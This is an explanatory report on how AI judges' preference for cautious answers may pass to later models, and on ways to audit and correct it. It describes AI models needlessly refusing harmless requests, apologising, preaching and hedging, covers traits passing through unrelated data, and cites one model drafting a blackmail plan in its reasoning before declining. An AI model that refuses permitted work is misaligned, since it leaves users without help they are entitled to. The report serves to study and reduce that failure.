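Caution was not among the seven traits, and no judge chose the winners. The newest model always won, to represent users who keep preferring the latest version, but real judges might stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. Roe and colleagues name excessive hedging as a habit that human raters may reward and that developers should track. That example is doubtful, given evidence that judges and reward models usually give hedging lower scores. Refusing sensitive requests would be a better example.

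Models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits, which is called subliminal learning. In the usual demonstration, a teacher model told to be obsessed with cats continues lists of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those lists sometimes becomes fond of cats too. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), numerical labels for an unrelated task passed on part of the teacher's visual preference and made the student's wording more like the teacher's. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, subliminal learning may matter less for developers who train all of a model's weights.

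Kim and Choi repeated their animal experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In 7 of 12 settings, the policy's preference shifted measurably at some point, and in 4 of those the shift also appeared in its answers to questions about its own manner. By the end of training, 6 settings showed a shift, but in 2 of them the policy had moved away from the judge's preference. In a loop, such a reversal would correspond to a negative g.

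Hidden transfer seems most likely when a model judges its own successor, since Kim and Choi detected none from larger judges, even those from the policy's own model family. In preliminary results, Magistrali and colleagues report that a judge that wrote out its choice between two answers passed on its preference more strongly when the preference came from fine-tuning. They found no significant effect when it came only from the prompt. A safety-tuned judge's caution would also come from fine-tuning, but neither group tested caution.

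### Over-refusal since 2023

Needless refusals seem to have become less common over time, which suggests that caution has not grown unchecked from one generation of models to the next. Lambert recalls that in 2023 several prominent models refused innocuous requests because of single words such as "kill". When asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), one early chat model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Claude 2.1 refused a similar request about Python programs.

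Lambert says such refusals have since become less prominent as developers have settled on a narrower set of harms and built tests for over-refusal. He gives no refusal rates, so this is an experienced practitioner's impression, not a measurement. He also warns against blaming the early refusals on training alone, because they also reflected deployment settings such as the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions placed before the user's message. Changing those settings could reduce refusals without making the model itself any less cautious. Sending the same harmless requests to open models from each year, with no system prompt, would give a cleaner trend.

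*You Shouldn't Have Asked* measured a trend in apologies, which had almost disappeared from OpenAI and Anthropic models' refusals by early 2026. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had found that earlier judges from both companies strongly preferred apologies. If that preference had passed unchecked into later models, apologies should have remained common. Evidently a judge's preference doesn't have to come to dominate later models, though the companies may never have used those judges for training, or may have deliberately trained the apologies away.

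A fall in refusals doesn't show that preference labels are free of bias, because developers also train against over-refusal. That training lowers a in the recursion. If a drops from 4 points to 1 while g stays at 0.5, a bias of 12 points falls to 7, 4.5 and 3.3 over three rounds and settles at 2, although every judge still passes half its bias to the next. The policy could also refuse less often but remain lenient toward refusals when it acts as a judge.

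Even with g greater than 1, developers could keep the bias from growing if they corrected it early enough. With g at 1.1 and corrections that bring a down to −2, a bias of 12 points falls to 11.2 and then 10.3. If the bias had started above 20 points, it would have grown despite the same corrections. A falling refusal rate therefore suggests only that ordinary corrections have outweighed any growth, and the value of g remains unknown.

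Those corrections may be missing when other companies build on a finished assistant. Lambert notes that much fine-tuning now starts from models that have already been through extensive post-training, and that removing over-refusal from these models can be much harder than avoiding it by starting from a pretrained model. Running several more rounds of DPO on such a model, with each round starting from the previous round's result, would resemble the conditions in which Roe and colleagues saw traits grow.

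## Ways to measure and correct a judge's caution

A developer can measure a judge's caution before training on its labels by having people and the judge label the same pairs of responses. If the judge favors refusals more than people do, the best-tested remedy is to write rules for when and how to refuse and have a model apply them as part of the reward. Using several judges helps less because current models make many of the same mistakes.

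### An audit that a developer could run

The developer first collects pairs of answers, one direct and one cautious, ideally from the data the judge will label. Refusals and hedges need separate audits, so this example uses only refusals as the cautious answers.

People who haven't seen the answers then sort the prompts into harmless, ambiguous and harmful. This sorting is difficult. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) compared human and automatic sorting of the same prompts at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Human labelers agreed with only 85% of the automatic decisions that the model should answer a prompt. Several people should therefore sort each prompt, and any prompts they disagree about can go in the ambiguous group.

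Next, the judge and people from the chosen reference group pick the better answer in each pair. The judge sees every pair in both orders. The judge and the people need the same instructions, or the effect of different instructions could be mistaken for bias. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, for example, the human annotators had training and a detailed rubric that the AI judges didn't get.

The developer reports the difference between the judge and people separately for each group of prompts. In this invented example, the last column shows what happens after the developer tells the judge to prefer direct answers.

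| Prompts | People choose the refusal | Judge chooses the refusal | Bias toward caution | Bias after the new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10% | 22% | +12 points | +1 point |
| Ambiguous | 45% | 60% | +15 points | −2 points |
| Harmful | 90% | 93% | +3 points | −20 points |

The audit has to include harmful prompts because only they show that, with the new instruction, the judge rejects many refusals that people want. The instruction looks successful on the harmless and ambiguous prompts.

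Tests on harmless prompts can't replace tests on harmful ones. Across the open models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often it complied with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that look unsafe, the Indian model Airavata refused 41% of the harmless prompts and complied with 12% of the harmful ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, both rates were below 1%. These rates are for models answering users, but a judge could also make both kinds of error.

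### How many pairs the audit needs

A standard formula gives the number of labels needed from each group of raters:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is roughly how often raters choose the refusal, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With p at 50% and d at 10 points, n is about 390 pairs. The audit would need that many for each of the three groups of prompts, or about 1,170 in total. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many.

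The formula assumes that the people and the judge label different pairs. If they label the same pairs and usually agree, the comparison needs fewer pairs. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, about 230 pairs per group of prompts are enough to detect a 10-point difference.

An audit in which three judges label 390 pairs has 390 observations, because votes on the same pair aren't independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges compare good and bad answers, then repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs. On questions about whether an answer stays on topic, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

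### Checking the pairs and counting refusals

Even an unbiased judge can produce training data that teaches over-refusal if refusals seldom appear as the losing answer. For example, the first policy that Mu and colleagues trained on human labels refused every harmless prompt in the test set. The labelers had rated answers to both harmful and harmless prompts, but only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal as a bad example, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones.

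Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but it was enough to make the policy refuse everything. The researchers then replaced a poor answer to each harmless prompt with a stock refusal, and the next policy did not have this problem. Developers should therefore audit the judge and also count how often refusals win and lose in their data.

A language model can probably do this counting. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B to sort more than seven million answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. The researchers chose judges from two model families so that the results wouldn't depend on one family's standard of safety.

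The two judges agreed far more closely on refusals of harmless prompts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85) than on harmful compliance. On one test set, they put Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal rate at 8.6% and 8.7%, but its harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference. It seems reasonable to let a model count refusals but have people check which answers are harmful.

One of the researchers checked 50 answers by hand and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. The paper says the judges disagreed on all 50, but that can't be correct, because a person can agree with at most one of two conflicting labels and these counts add up to 88. The check therefore doesn't show which judge to trust when they disagree.

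### Rules for when and how to refuse

Mu and colleagues developed rule-based rewards, which replace a judge's general impression of safety with answers to narrow questions. The researchers start with a written policy on which requests the model should answer, which it should decline, and what a good refusal looks like. For most harmful requests, a good refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. In a good refusal to someone who talks about self-harm, the model acknowledges the person's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help.

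The researchers break the policy into 21 statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "it refuses", "it contains disallowed content" or "it criticizes the user's morals". A language model called the grader estimates the probability that each relevant statement is true. The training system adds these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary reward:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ...

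The φ terms are mostly the grader's probabilities, and the w terms are the weights. To set the weights, the researchers have a model write one ideal answer and several flawed ones for each prompt. The policy determines the correct ranking of these answers, and a fitting procedure adjusts the weights so that, as far as possible, each better answer outscores each worse one by at least 1.

Suppose an overcautious reward model scores a refusal of a harmless request at 1.2 and a full answer at 0.9. If the feature "it refuses" has a weight of −1.3 for harmless requests, the refusal's total falls to −0.1 and the full answer leads by 1.0. For requests that the model should decline, refusing raises the score instead.

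The researchers compared three large models. Team members who knew the policy well rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The prompts included 283 that a model should answer and 70 that it should refuse.

| Source of safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness data | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
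| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed most of the needless refusals that came with human safety labels, but allowed a few more unsafe answers. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful those answers are. The human labelers had detailed instructions and months of experience, so careless labeling probably doesn't explain the extra refusals.

Another test is more relevant to correcting a biased judge. Using smaller policies, the researchers added the rules to two reward models that already encouraged over-refusal. This cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points for the reward model trained on the human safety labels and by about 10 points for the one trained on outdated safety data. The same method should work when the caution comes from an AI judge, since the fitting procedure uses only the reward model's scores. But nobody seems to have tried it on a reward model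 trained on a safety-tuned judge's labels.

The method needed only 518 human-labeled answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's prompts. But someone has to write the policy and test the prompts, and the grader has to run throughout training. The grader also needs to be a capable model. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on harmless prompts, versus 1.5% with the largest.

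It is also hard to write rules for qualities such as good essay writing, so the ordinary reward model still has to score those. The rules can also introduce caution themselves. Under this policy, an ideal reply about self-harm includes a disclaimer. An ideal refusal of a criminal request must contain an apology, so a developer who copied the rules would train the model to apologize when it refuses such requests.

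### Separate scores for refusal and quality

A simpler approach is to score refusal separately from the rest of the answer. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses a Skywork reward model to score the answer's quality and GPT-5-mini to score how strongly the answer refuses. The policy's reward is the average of the two scores.

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. The quality model gives a refusal 0.7 and a full answer 0.6, while the refusal judge gives them 0 and 1. The averages are 0.35 for the refusal and 0.80 for the full answer, so the full answer ranks higher even though the quality model scored it slightly lower.

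For harmful prompts, a moderation classifier gives the final answer a higher score the less harmful content it contains. A blunt refusal and a safe, useful reply can both score close to the maximum, so an answer doesn't score higher just for refusing.

The "competing rewards" in the title apply to harmful prompts, where the model earns one reward for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a cap, and another for ending with a safe answer. Kim and Kumar argue that a model that can think through the harmful reading of a request can better judge whether the request is really harmful.

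The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 when trained without the reward for harmful reasoning. However, both versions used the same separate scores for quality and refusal, so the improvement isn't evidence that separating them helps. No one seems to have tested the effect of that separation alone.

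Separate scoring also requires the developer to know which training prompts are harmless. If a harmful prompt is mislabeled as harmless, the refusal score will penalize the policy for declining it. The refusal judge's five-point scale also counts hedging as a mild refusal, so a policy trained on it might learn to sound more certain than it should.

The competing rewards also have drawbacks. In one example, the trained model works out a blackmail plan in its reasoning before declining to help, so a developer might want to hide the reasoning from users. Training was also unstable. When a single reward covered both the reasoning and the answer, harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers less helpful. Giving each part its own reward fixed this, but the researchers still had to average the weights of four training runs to get a reliable model.

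### Instructions against preaching

The easiest way to correct a judge's caution is to add a sentence to its prompt. *Constitutional AI* gave the labeler a set of principles, one of which was to avoid preachy answers, and the resulting models were almost never evasive. Mu and colleagues object that the method's general guidelines, such as choosing the less harmful response, leave the model to decide what counts as harmful.

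Their own rule against preaching is narrower, since the grader only has to judge whether an answer contains judgmental language, such as "That request is reprehensible". The largest grader was right 91% of the time. Policies trained with the rules refused in a better style than the policy trained only for helpfulness. But training on human safety labels improved style too, and the style measure includes apologies and brevity, so the effect on preaching is unclear.

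Such a principle changes the tone of refusals more than their number, because a policy could satisfy it by politely refusing a harmless request. A developer who wants fewer refusals has to state in the prompt that a full answer to a harmless request is better than a refusal.

Even then, a safety-tuned judge may not follow the instruction. In Ko and colleagues' test, GPT-4o usually picked the safer answer despite a prompt to disregard safety. The developer can check for this by running the audit twice on the same pairs, with and without the new sentence, which requires no extra human labels.

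### Helpful-only labelers

Replacing the judge with a helpful-only model removes the safety training that may have caused the bias. Ko and colleagues' helpful-only judge chose the safer answer much less often than the conventional judge did. But replacing the judge may also remove caution that people want. Mu and colleagues found that, on requests a model should decline, their helpful-only reward model didn't separate good refusals from answers with disallowed content.

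This clearly affected the trained policy. In the researchers' automatic grading, 31% of its answers to unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, contained unsafe content, compared with 4% for the policy trained with rules.

A helpful-only model can still be useful if it doesn't have to decide which answer is better. The grader for the rule-based rewards was a helpful-only model, which the researchers chose because it was more precise at identifying disallowed content. It judged narrow questions about each answer, and the written policy determined how much each judgment counted. A developer could also use a helpful-only judge for harmless prompts and a different judge for the rest, if they can sort the prompts reliably.

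The main practical difficulty is getting a model without safety training. Companies don't usually sell access to such versions of their assistants, so most developers would have to train their own, as Ko and colleagues did.

### Panels of judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether a panel of models chooses the safer answer more reliably than a single judge. They formed one panel from the larger model in each family and another from the smaller ones. For a third, they picked Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because these models agreed well with people, resisted misleading wording, or had biases that might cancel out. Each panel decided by majority vote.

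The panels agreed with human annotators on 70 to 71% of pairs. Individual judges agreed on 62 to 71%, averaging 67%, so the panels did better than the average judge but no better than the best one. The hand-picked panel was least affected by misleading wording, but apologies and the order of the answers still influenced its verdicts.

The individual judges' results suggest why the apology effect remained in the majority vote. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet had nearly opposite position biases, which could partly cancel. But both favored answers with an added apology, so together they could outvote Command R Plus, whose choices the apology barely affected.

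Averaging across judges removes only the errors that differ between them. If three judges favor refusals by 10, 12 and 14 points more than people do, their average is still 12 points too high. Adding a hundred similar judges would make the average steadier, but it would stay at about 12 points too high.

Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose that, on some kind of pair, people prefer the refusal half the time, while each judge picks it 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three judges picks the refusal 65% of the time, and a majority of nine picks it 73% of the time. The bias grows from 10 points with one judge to 23 with nine.

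Real judges don't err independently, so a panel is also less useful against random mistakes than its size suggests. The effective number of independent judges is approximately

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset that Ko and colleagues also used. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, while the average member was right on 71%.

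The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested judges for online shopping data, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference among leading models on a general test set, where the correlation was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. Mixing model sizes worked better. On the safety pairs, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 2.0 to 3.1 and the majority's accuracy from 67% to 71%.

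Better ways of combining the votes don't seem to solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Established methods that weight judges by their reliability closed such gaps by at most 11%, even with access to the correct answers.

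None of these correlations shows that the shared errors favor caution. A low correlation wouldn't rule out a shared bias either, since judges can make mistakes on different pairs and still all favor refusals slightly too often. Only comparing the judges with people on the same pairs can reveal such a bias. A developer who wants to use a panel should therefore use the audit to find some judges that are more cautious than people and others that are less cautious, and then audit the panel's combined verdicts as if they came from a single judge.
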